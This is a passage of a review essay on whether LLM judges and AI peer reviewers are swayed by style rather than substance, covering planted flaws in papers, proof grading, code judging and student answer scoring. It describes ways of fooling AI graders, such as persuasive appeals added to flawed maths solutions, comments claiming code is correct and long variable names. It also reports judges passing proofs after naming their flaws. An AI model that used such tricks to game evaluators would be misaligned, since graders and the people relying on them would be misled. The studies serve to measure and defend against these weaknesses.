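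The published margins of error for the two rates are too small. They match the variance for 100 pairs, but the standard error is the square root of the variance. For a rate near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.05, not the 0.0025 in the paper. The fall in Qwen3.5-27B's recognition rate from 0.51 to 0.44 could therefore be chance, but DeepSeek's fall from 0.76 to 0.40 could not.

On average, the judges did slightly better when the weak ideas came in persuasive language, the opposite of what we'd expect if such language regularly hid weaknesses. For OpenReviewer without literature, the Adversarial Win Rate was 0.61 and the Substance Recognition Rate only 0.16. The comparison isn't exact, because the two rates use different pairs and recognising an enriched version may be harder than rejecting a hollow one. Still, the paper's title describes Llama much better than it describes the other judges.

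The labels "strong" and "weak" are also uncertain. Human experts checked 240 pairs in which only the style was meant to change, and judged that the substance was unchanged in 92.5 percent. The figure was 87.5 percent for versions written to sound grand, novel and useful at once. Ji and colleagues report no such check on the hollow, flawed and enriched versions, so some of the "weak" ideas may have been about as good as the originals.

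Even a modest effect of style can change which ideas a judge selects. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in their plain versions and again in each style. Changing the style replaced 4.6 percent of the top 5 and 15.9 percent of the top 30, or about five ideas in 30. A harmless paraphrase would probably have caused some of these changes too. Changes to substance or logic moved ideas an average of 2.9 places in the rankings, compared with 1.9 for changes to rhetoric. None of the judges was a leading commercial model, so the results may not apply to the systems that conferences would use.

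### Broken reasoning in full papers

Dycke and Gurevych used GPT-4o-mini to add reasoning errors to 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing, breaking the links between results, conclusions and findings.

The model separated findings from their support by turning a correlation into a cause, reversing cause and effect, or removing a condition that limited the claim. In one paper, it changed the claim that a system beat text-only systems and earlier speech models to the claim that the system beat all existing models. It broke conclusions by adding results that the experiments hadn't produced. For example, it added an invented 7 percent gain to a paper that reported a 5 percent gain in accuracy. It broke results by weakening or reversing them, so that the paper's conclusion no longer followed. In one table, it changed a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807.

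The researchers compared 391 flawed versions of papers with 540 versions containing harmless edits. None of the 12 automatic reviewers responded significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits, whether measured by their scores, share of positive remarks or attention to soundness.

The researchers also divided each reviewer's extra response to the flaws by its usual variation after harmless edits. The result was 0.13 for the most responsive reviewer and below 0.08 for the others. They then created an artificial reviewer built to mention every flaw and lower its score in response. Its result was 1.70, so the test can detect a reviewer that catches every flaw.

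The test might not recognise a reviewer that notices only some flaws, because the real reviews were so inconsistent. After harmless edits to a paper, the new review and the original one had only 27 to 57 percent of their points in common, depending on the reviewer. A few extra criticisms of the reasoning could easily go unnoticed among so many other changes.

Some of the flaws were also debatable. Three language researchers judged that 90 percent of the edits they checked had made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed. Human reviewers might also pass over a claim to beat "all existing models", but the study didn't test them on the same papers. The language models included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have overtaken. The result is good evidence that these older systems were not very sensitive to broken reasoning. It doesn't show that polished writing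 was the cause, because the researchers never put the same flaws into badly written papers.

### How many flaws newer systems catch

Newer systems catch more planted flaws, but results vary widely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors in ten psychology papers and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, so they often missed different errors. This weakens Baumann and colleagues' argument that adding more models does little good, at least for finding mistakes. But the study didn't count false alarms, and combining several reviews would also combine their false alarms.

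In all seven errors that every system missed, the researchers had deleted information rather than changed it. A wrong number can contradict another number in the paper, but a reviewer can notice an omission only by knowing what should have been there. This suggests that the systems may also struggle to detect empty research, whose main fault is what it leaves out.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four language models review each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models then reviewed a version of each article with one flaw planted in its methods or statistics. The weakest model detected the flaw in 17.0 percent of cases and the strongest in 60.5 percent.

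Errors that researchers make by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of 91 author-confirmed errors in 83 published papers. No model found more than 21.1 percent of them. At most 6.1 percent of the errors a model reported were among those 91, although some of the others may have been real but unconfirmed. When the models reviewed a paper again, they rarely found the same errors. SPOT's low figures partly reflect the age of the models, so they can't show how much harder accidental errors are to find.

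### Harshness is not discernment

A reviewer that criticises everything may seem hard to fool. In Hamroun's study, the AI reviewers recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews of unaltered articles (75.6 percent). The rate ranged from 17.5 percent for the most lenient model to 100 percent for the harshest.

Suppose an editor has 100 sound papers and 100 flawed ones. One reviewer rejects 90 of each, while another rejects 10 of the sound papers and 60 of the flawed ones. The harsh reviewer stops more flawed papers, but the editor learns nothing from a rejection because this reviewer rejects sound papers just as often. A paper rejected by the more lenient reviewer is six times as likely to be flawed as sound. A model that recommends major revision or rejection for every published article is even more extreme than the harsh reviewer.

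Hamroun goes a little too far in treating the harsh recommendations as a sign that the models can't recognise good papers. Good journals often ask for major revisions before publishing a paper, and a published paper can still have faults. But the models' harshness can't have come mainly from careful checking, because they differed enormously about the same articles and even the best of them missed about two in five planted flaws.

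A reviewer can fail by missing a real problem or by inventing one. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) gives the example of a review that says a paper's test data leaked into training, although the paper describes a clean separation. Adding criticisms can lead to fewer missed problems but more invented ones. When the study's system searched for as many concerns as possible, it had not yet confirmed, narrowed or rejected 96.3 percent of them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that people in the AAAI-26 pilot valued the AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained about nitpicking.

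Zubeldia and colleagues checked the reviews of their clean copies for clear false alarms about citations, mathematics, numbers and other matters. They used three models from different companies to judge whether a review had found a planted error. All three agreed in 93.5 percent of 4,084 cases, so the count of detections is fairly repeatable, but the models could still make the same mistake.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra rated papers harshly but did not reliably distinguish strong papers from weak ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 is a weak acceptance, they gave almost every paper a 2. They gave a 1 or a 2 to most papers that had won awards at major conferences (16 of 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 18 of 20 for GPT-6 Astra). On papers from ICLR 2026, their ratings were no better than chance at separating accepted papers from rejected ones (AUCs of 0.49 and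 0.51).

The same models did better when asked what percentage of submissions each paper would beat. Their AUCs rose to 0.66 and 0.72, so they could partly tell which papers were better, although their ratings didn't show it. Gemini 4 Argon did well on both measures, with an AUC of 0.84 for its ratings and 0.92 for its percentages. These comparisons used at most 40 papers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

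Some harsh reviewers can still recognise good papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) had a language model write meta-reviews, which weigh a paper's other reviews and recommend a decision. The model recommended accepting only 44 of 230 ICLR 2025 papers, while the conference accepted 107. It was too strict by the conference's standard, but it chose well, since the conference had accepted all 44 of its picks, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Some of the credit probably belongs to the reviewers whose work the meta-reviews summarised.

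A harsher version of a model can also find more real problems. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compared Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5, from September, on 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62 percent of them and Opus 5.5 only 10 percent. Opus 5.5 typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses listed for 30 papers against the papers' text and judged 83 percent of Opus 5.5's and 87 percent of Opus 4.6's to be real. At those rates, Opus 5.5 would find roughly 22 real weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 roughly 10.

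The extra weaknesses may have been minor, and another model checked them. The two versions also ranked a separate set of 57 papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, so they differed mostly in how severely they judged papers. The conference will announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, so nobody can yet check which version predicted them better.

### Concerns that don't lower the score

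A reviewer who notices a flaw helps an editor only if the reviewer also gives it the right weight. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* tested this by removing the scores and recommendations from Opus 4.6's reviews of 22 papers, then asking the model to rate each paper from the remaining criticism alone. The model favoured accepting 82 percent of the papers in its original reviews, but 36 percent when it saw only its own criticism.

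Opus 4.6's original scores were much more generous than the written reviews seemed to justify, possibly because reviews list faults in more detail than merits. When it saw the paper as well as the criticism, it favoured accepting 64 percent of papers, so something in the papers made it more generous. This could have been good research that the reviews hadn't described fully, or persuasive presentation. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't change how the papers were written. The gap was much smaller for Opus 5.5, which favoured accepting 14 percent in its original reviews and 7 percent from the criticism alone.

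Models can also find the same problem but weigh it differently. Four leading models reviewed a paper that had won an award at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. All four found the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but their ratings were 4, 4, 3 and 2.

A reviewer can reasonably give a high score despite a stated concern, since a small inconsistency shouldn't be enough to reject an excellent paper. Some evidence suggests that models give more weight to serious problems. Across 678 reviews by the same four models, criticisms of how a paper tested its method were more common in reviews that favoured rejection, while complaints about limited scope were more common in those that favoured acceptance. But no merit elsewhere in a paper can make up for invented evidence. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that fabricated papers often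 received scores high enough for acceptance, even from AI reviewers that had raised integrity concerns about them.

### Telling a missed flaw from a hidden one

Some flaws can't be found in a paper's text, however plainly it is written. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study of hidden errors in research by AI systems, such as faults in how a system had run its experiments. Half of the cases were flawed, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. An audit of the manuscript alone was right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for an audit that also had records of the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that when automated checkers had the logs, they caught nearly all planted failures in how experiments were run. A reviewer who had only the paper would have gained little from reading it better or resisting its style.

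For visible flaws, the best test would compare all four versions in the table at the start of this section: a plain idea, an overconfident one, a flawed one and a confident flawed one. If the flaw hurt an idea's evaluation less in confident language than in plain language, that would be evidence that style hides flaws. SciStyleBench contains all four versions, but its published rates combine them with others, so the rates don't answer the question.

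*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that giving models a paper's figures along with its text slightly raised the scores they gave and reduced the number of errors they detected. This is consistent with figures making a paper seem more convincing and drawing attention away from its faults. But figures are also evidence, which could justify a higher score, and processing images may leave a model less able to check the text.

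Some evidence also suggests that hiding a paper's weaknesses doesn't help it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* deleted the passages in which authors admitted limitations or reported negative results from 21 papers. As a control, it deleted background text of similar length from the same papers. Removing the admissions lowered the average ranking by 1.1 percentage points with the two GPT models and 1.4 with Opus 5.5, though both changes were small enough to be chance. If the models had been penalising the admissions, the rankings should have risen. Opus 5.5 favoured accepting the same four papers either way. But the deletions covered only weaknesses that authors had admitted, and the experiment didn't test whether the models could find those weaknesses without being told.

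## How graders of mathematics, code and student work respond to surface features

Style bias is easier to measure when someone can check the answer. A wrong sum is wrong in any wording, and renaming a program's variables doesn't change what the program does. A fair judge should therefore reach the same verdict, but LLM judges often don't. In mathematics, persuasive remarks usually change scores by a few percent, and not always upwards. In code, a single comment can change the verdict on more than a tenth of programs. Leading models also accept many flawed proofs, though it is less clear that their style is the reason. But a system that scored student answers by looking for specific content was hardly affected by padding or spelling mistakes.

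### Earlier findings

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested models on pseudo-profound sentences, which sound deep but mean nothing. An invented example is "Silence is the horizon on which meaning learns to breathe." GPT-4 and most of the other models rated such sentences above the midpoint of a profundity scale. The models may only have been rating how the sentences sound, and all of them are now old. The closest recent test, by Ji and colleagues, compared hollow and solid research ideas. It almost always fooled one small model and hardly ever fooled another.

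In 2024, Stephan and colleagues found that judges comparing two answers to a mathematics problem tended to prefer the stronger model's answer, even when it was wrong. Gonzalez and colleagues interpret this as a preference for authoritative writing. Alternatively, judges that can't solve the problem themselves may be making a sensible guess, because the stronger model is usually right.

Leading models can now solve far harder problems, so they should need to guess less often, but cheaper models may still have the same weakness. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried several cheaper models as proof checkers and rejected them all because they were either too inaccurate or strongly biased towards certain models' solutions. By contrast, self-preference was negligible in Gonzalez and colleagues' tests, changing scores by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1 after they adjusted for the quality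 of each proof.

Two other studies from 2024 tested fake references. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* added them to some answers and rich formatting to others, and found that both could sway LLM judges. CALM, an automated test for 12 kinds of bias in judges, also included fake citations. Four of the five judges in Soumik's 2026 test still preferred rich formatting. More recent experiments have tested a simpler appeal to authority, just stating that an expert wrote or approved the answer, and found weak and inconsistent effects.

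### Persuasive remarks in mathematics answers

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to university level. GPT-4o wrote a flawed solution to each question, and people checked the solutions. The researchers then added one of seven kinds of persuasive remark to each solution without changing the mathematics, and 14 LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

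The remarks appealed to:

- consistency with the judge's past marks
- the effort the author had made (reciprocity)
- the judge's identity as a logical and accurate model
- an expert's approval (authority)
- the judge's pride (flattery)
- the number of people who agreed (majority)
- sympathy for the author's difficulties (pity)

The paper prints full results for four of the judges. Averaged over the six benchmarks, their scores changed by these percentages:

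| Appeal | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +2.4 | +4.0 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Identity | +1.5 | +1.1 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| Authority | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.6 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Majority | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| Pity | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

Hwang and colleagues report that appeals to authority raised scores by an average of 2.49 percent, but that average includes only the 18 of 24 cases in which the score rose. Across all 24, the average rise is about 1.5 percent, most of it from GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four judges. GPT-4o gave lower scores on five of the six benchmarks when an expert had supposedly approved the solution.

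The figures for the other appeals have the same problem. Even if a remark had no effect, random variation would raise the score in about half of the cases, and the average of only those cases would always be positive. Appeals to the majority raised the score in 11 of 24 cases, about what chance would produce. Appeals to consistency and reciprocity raised it in 22 and 23 cases, respectively, so those effects are almost certainly real.

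The effects are small in absolute terms. The largest rise in the table's underlying data was from 3.88 to 4.19, for GPT-3.5 on one benchmark. Switching judges made a much bigger difference. Without any added remark, GPT-3.5 scored the same flawed solutions 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than GPT-4o did. Combining two appeals had a larger effect on Qwen 2.5 14B. The most effective of the 21 possible pairs raised its scores by 5.8 to 10.6 percent, depending on the benchmark.

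Small effects can still change a choice between two similar answers. When Qwen 2.5 14B compared 100 pairs of solutions, one group of solutions won 36 percent of the comparisons without persuasive remarks and 42 percent with an appeal to consistency. The other group's share of wins hardly changed, so most of the extra wins came from comparisons that would have been ties.

Hwang and colleagues didn't add a neutral sentence of similar length as a control, so some of the changes may come from the extra text. All four judges in the table are well behind current models. The results from GPT-4o suggest that a better judge may lower scores for some kinds of persuasion rather than ignore them, so the score would still depend on something other than the mathematics.

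### Proofs that look rigorous

A judge can often mark a calculation by checking the final answer, but to mark a proof it must check that each step follows from the earlier ones. The false-acceptance rate is the share of flawed proofs that a judge passes.

In Gonzalez and colleagues' study of university-level proofs, the seven AI judges, marking to the standards of a university course, passed between about a third and three quarters of the proofs that human experts had failed. The rates were 34.4 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro, 35.1 for DeepSeek-V3, 39.4 for Grok 4, 41.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, 41.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 59.5 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 72.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Some of the judges' errors were minor, because a pass required at least 0.9 out of 1 and the experts gave 0.75 to a proof with a single small, isolated mistake.

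The judges had to give a score before writing any explanation, which may have made them less careful. But even when they were allowed to write an analysis, they often described a serious flaw and then passed the proof or gave it too high a mark, much as some AI reviewers recommend papers despite the problems they have listed. Several judges gave far too much credit in combinatorics, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were harsher than the experts in complex analysis, where they penalised proofs for omissions that an expert would accept.

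Kong, Wu and colleagues (*AdvancedMathBench*, 2026) tested newer models on 888 AI-written proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate level to exams for doctoral students. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training had checked every proof in full and separated fatal errors from easily repaired ones.

| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted (%) | Sound proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 26.2 | 21.6 |
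| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 26.7 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0 | 6.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1 | 3.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the reviews that beat human experts in King and Worthington's study, where it made few false criticisms. When grading proofs, it rarely rejected a sound one but accepted more than three in five flawed ones. If half the proofs submitted to it were flawed, about 39 percent of those it accepted would be flawed. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the figure would be about 25 percent. Proofs are very different from the papers in the Harvard study, but the result suggests that a reviewer can make few false criticisms and still miss many errors.

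Strictness explains some of the differences between models, but not all of them, since GLM-5.2 did better than GPT-5.2 on both measures.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed the easy cases. They had another model check each proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. But counting only the verdict makes the judges look better than they were. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3 percent of the flawed proofs, but it rejected only 55.1 percent with an explanation that adequately matched the experts' analysis.

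Other studies also find large differences between judges. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions to a set of proof problems an average of 47.0 percent. GPT-5.4 gave them the same average, while Claude gave its own solutions 58.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1 percent. GPT-5.4 also matched the human average for Gemini's solutions. Errors can cancel out in an average, but the result is still good evidence that AI judges don't always mark generously.

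*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions to US mathematical olympiad problems. People had planted errors in the solutions to lower the mark by a chosen amount. Two experts graded each solution from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no model agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other. But the experts gave the same mark only 58 percent of the time, so a model that differs from one expert by a point isn't necessarily wrong.

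None of these results establishes that a rigorous appearance caused the false acceptances. The clearest sign of such an effect comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which examined an automated grader's errors. The grader tended to give too much credit to proofs with an elaborate framework and technical vocabulary, without checking whether the framework applied. One solution built a long argument around a "height function" without showing that the paths in the problem didn't cross, as the argument required. Still, the grader wasn't generous overall, since it marked solutions too low by more than a point slightly more often than too high (12.2 percent against 10.8).

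The error may also arise because the judge forms an overall impression, which can lead it to miss one bad step in a long argument, whatever the style. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that ordinary judges repeatedly accepted flawed research-level proofs, while a system that checked every step caught the fatal flaw in all ten flawed proofs and passed eight of eleven sound ones. With so few flawed proofs, the system's true detection rate could be as low as about 75 percent, but the improvement is hard to explain by chance.

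### Marks for empty answers

AI judges sometimes give credit when there is no answer. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, some models produced no proof, leaving only the problem statement and an error message. Human experts gave these submissions a zero. GPT-5.2 Pro, the closest of the seven judges to the experts overall, repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5. In one case, its explanation credited the submission for including the problem's context and formatting, but the explanation came after the score, so formatting may not have been the real reason.

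*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) suggests another cause, which is that the grader fills in what an answer is missing. When the researchers replaced students' science answers with a single uninformative word, the grader marked 4.6 percent of these answers correct and 5 percent partly correct. In some cases, it credited the student with a detailed explanation that appeared only in the reference answer. This fault is different from being swayed by the writing, but it could also lead a judge to overrate vague answers, because they leave more to fill in.

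### Names and comments in computer code

Changing a program's comments (notes for human readers) or variable names doesn't change how it runs. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used this fact to test eight LLM judges, which had to decide whether each program did its task. They collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages, all written by people for a beginners' programming contest. After removing the original comments, they made six kinds of change that didn't affect what the programs did.

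For incorrect programs in Python, four of the judges wrongly accepted these percentages:

| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 36.5 | 19.3 | 16.5 |
| Comment claiming the code is correct | 49.0 | 48.2 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Comment crediting an expert | 39.2 | 39.8 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 29.0 | 32.2 | 13.2 | 15.1 |
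| Comments misdescribing the task | 17.5 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| Long random variable names | 44.6 | 48.2 | 31.0 | 18.1 |
| One unused function | 32.8 | 43.2 | 19.8 | 17.2 |

A comment claiming that the code was correct had the most consistent upward effect. It made all four judges accept more incorrect programs, by 12 to 25 percentage points. With 200 programs, differences of that size are too large to be chance, but the two- or three-point differences for expert authorship could easily be due to chance.

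The same comment also made the judges accept more of the correct programs, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate for them from 64.2 to 82.8 percent. Because the model had been too strict, its overall accuracy rose slightly, from about 72 to 74 percent, even though it also accepted many more incorrect programs. Overall accuracy alone could therefore make this bias look like an improvement.

Appeals to authority had little effect, as with the mathematics judges, but the judges accepted fewer correct programs when a comment said that a beginner had written them. With that comment, Claude accepted only 53.2 percent of the correct Python programs, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 84.7 to 79.6 percent. Comments that misdescribed the task did even more harm, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Java programs by 26.7 points. A misleading comment is a real fault, since it could confuse the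 next person to work on the program, but the judges only had to decide whether the code worked.

The result for variable names is the most relevant to jargon. Moon and colleagues replaced every name with 24 random letters, which makes a program harder for people to read and gives the judge less information about what each variable does. All four judges still accepted incorrect Python programs more often. The researchers also varied the length of the names for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One-letter names made it less likely to accept a program, while names of two or more letters made it more likely, and the effect grew with length.

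Moon and colleagues suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. Another explanation is that obscure code makes errors harder to find, and a judge that finds no error accepts the program. The two explanations would call for different remedies. Telling a judge to ignore the names might help if the judge is impressed by them, but not if it is missing errors.

Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect across judges and languages. Adding eight raised the share of incorrect programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5 to 53.4 percent. The extra functions also made the programs more than five times as long, so either length or apparent complexity could explain the increase.

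All eight judges date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better. In many cases, someone can also run the program to see whether it works instead of relying on a judge's impression, so the bias matters most where no tests exist.

### Informal and non-native student answers

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, studied whether judges penalise students who don't write in standard academic English. They wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three versions of each answer: one with grammatical errors, one in slang and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, informal language or writing style.

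Both judges ignored those instructions when grading essays. The average penalties, in points, were:

| Version of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In programming, none of the penalties was statistically significant. In mathematics, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing. With 12 comparisons across the two subjects, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

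Jadhav and colleagues conclude that style matters more when a task is more subjective. This is plausible, but the mathematics results are a poor test of it. Both judges gave almost every mathematics answer close to full marks, and their scores didn't correlate with the marks people gave. A judge that hardly distinguishes between answers can't show much style bias. The original answers were also all good, so the study doesn't show whether polished language would have rescued a wrong answer.

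The essay penalties may partly reflect changes in content, because putting an argument into slang can remove a qualification or a precise distinction in a way that rewording a mathematical step does not. The researchers don't report an independent check of the essays. Still, lost content seems unlikely to explain a penalty of almost two points.

These results seem to conflict with Macharla Vasu and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers barely distinguish native from non-native phrasing in research papers, but the experiments tested different kinds of writing. The non-native papers were fluent academic prose with a narrower vocabulary, whereas the student answers contained misused articles and prepositions. The judges also differed, and both that graded the essays are older models. AI judges may penalize visible errors much more than a limited vocabulary.

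### A scoring system that style hardly affected

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) found much weaker effects in a system that scores short written answers to questions about workplace and social situations. One question describes two friends who disagree about how to run a group project and asks how they could have worked together better. The test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration, so the quality of the writing shouldn't count. Both work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test.

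They took 545 real answers, averaging 54 words and 3.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and scored them again after various changes. They report the effects as Cohen's $d$, which expresses a difference in terms of how much scores normally vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score after the change} - \text{mean score before}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

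| Change to the answer | Mean score | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Repeating the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restating the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Adding a formulaic sentence | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Restating the situation made the answers 77 percent longer without changing the average score. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average by 0.17 points. An effect size ($d$) of 0.16 would move a typical answer from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile. Some of this gain may be fair, since respect is relevant to many of the situations.

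The system also tolerated many spelling errors. Randomly changing 30 percent of the characters lowered scores by only 0.13 points, although changing 40 percent lowered them steeply. Answers to a different question lost much more, scoring an average of 2.38 points if the two questions tested the same skill and 1.69 if they didn't. Fluent writing alone therefore didn't earn a good mark.

Complex wording had a little more influence than these results suggest. Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers at six reading levels. The simplest versions (Flesch–Kincaid grade 3.2) averaged 2.89 points, and the most complex (grade 13.2) averaged 3.22. The 0.33-point difference was twice the effect of the formulaic sentence. But the simplest versions were also about 13 percent shorter, so they may have lost some content.

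These effects are much smaller than the essay penalties that Jadhav and colleagues found, but the two studies' values of $d$ aren't comparable. Jadhav and colleagues divided the average penalty by how much the penalty varied between essays, not by how much the scores varied. Their $d$ for Llama's penalty on informal essays is as high as 4.25 because almost every essay lost a similar number of points. As a share of the available range, the informal essays lost 21 percent and the formulaic sentence gained 4 percent.

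The main difference in design is that a separate statistical formula, not Acuity's language model, sets the final score. For each question, the model looks for particular features, such as whether the student suggests a way to resolve the disagreement, and the formula converts these features into a score. The company fitted the formula to human ratings of 26,571 answers, so those ratings determine how much each feature counts. Padding can raise the score only if it makes the model detect a feature that it hadn't found before, which may be why the formulaic sentence helped and restating the situation didn't. The separation isn't perfect, however, because repeating an answer lowered its score even though the repeated version contained everything in the original.

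The design may not be the only reason the system was robust. It used GPT-5 models, which are much newer than the judges in the studies of persuasion, code and informal essays, and it scored short answers, where style has less room to matter. Walsh and Ivan didn't have the same models score the same answers directly, which would have shown how much the separate formula helped. The approach would also be harder to use for research papers, because the features of a good answer about teamwork are much easier to list in advance than those of a new discovery.

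## Whether human reviewers are fooled by the same things

People also rate work more highly when it looks technical, especially in subjects they know little about. In one experiment a meaningless equation raised ratings of research, and in many others people found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant brain science. People and AI differ most clearly in how they respond to long words. Human reviewers at ICLR stopped giving higher scores to abstracts full of them, while an AI reviewer kept favouring such abstracts. Researchers haven't tested people and AI on the same texts for equations, confident wording or faulty English, so it isn't clear which is easier to sway in those ways.

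### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether people admire mathematics they can't follow. It recruited 200 American adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's. Each person read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects", although neither abstract mentioned such effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

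The design accounts for any difference in quality between the two abstracts. Suppose they would receive $a$ and $b$ points without the equation, and the equation adds $e$. Half of the participants see the equation in the first abstract and rate that abstract $(a + e) - b$ points above the second. The other half see it in the second abstract and rate that one $(b + e) - a$ points above the first. The average of these differences is $e$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

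| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The intervals are calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper. Eriksson reports no effect in medicine, but the 16 people from that field are too few to rule out a large one. Experience didn't protect people, since the effect was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Reviewers from the same susceptible field would probably make the same error, so their mistakes wouldn't cancel out.

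Besides adding an equation, the extra sentence made the abstract longer and claimed a further result, so a reader who couldn't tell that the model was irrelevant might reasonably have thought the researchers had done more work. An irrelevant sentence without mathematics would have been a useful control. The participants also received 50 cents for about five minutes' work and weren't reviewing papers in their own fields. There appears to be no direct replication.

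### Irrelevant brain science

Researchers have studied a similar effect in psychology much more thoroughly. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people explanations of psychological findings, such as the tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact you know. The good explanation for this tendency was that people have trouble imagining the point of view of someone who lacks their knowledge, while the bad one merely restated the finding. Some versions of each also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

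*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the original study. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to the 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it.

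In their own online experiment, Väth and colleagues collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among less expert participants. In their statistical model, the benefit disappears somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience, and beyond that point irrelevant neuroscience lowers ratings.

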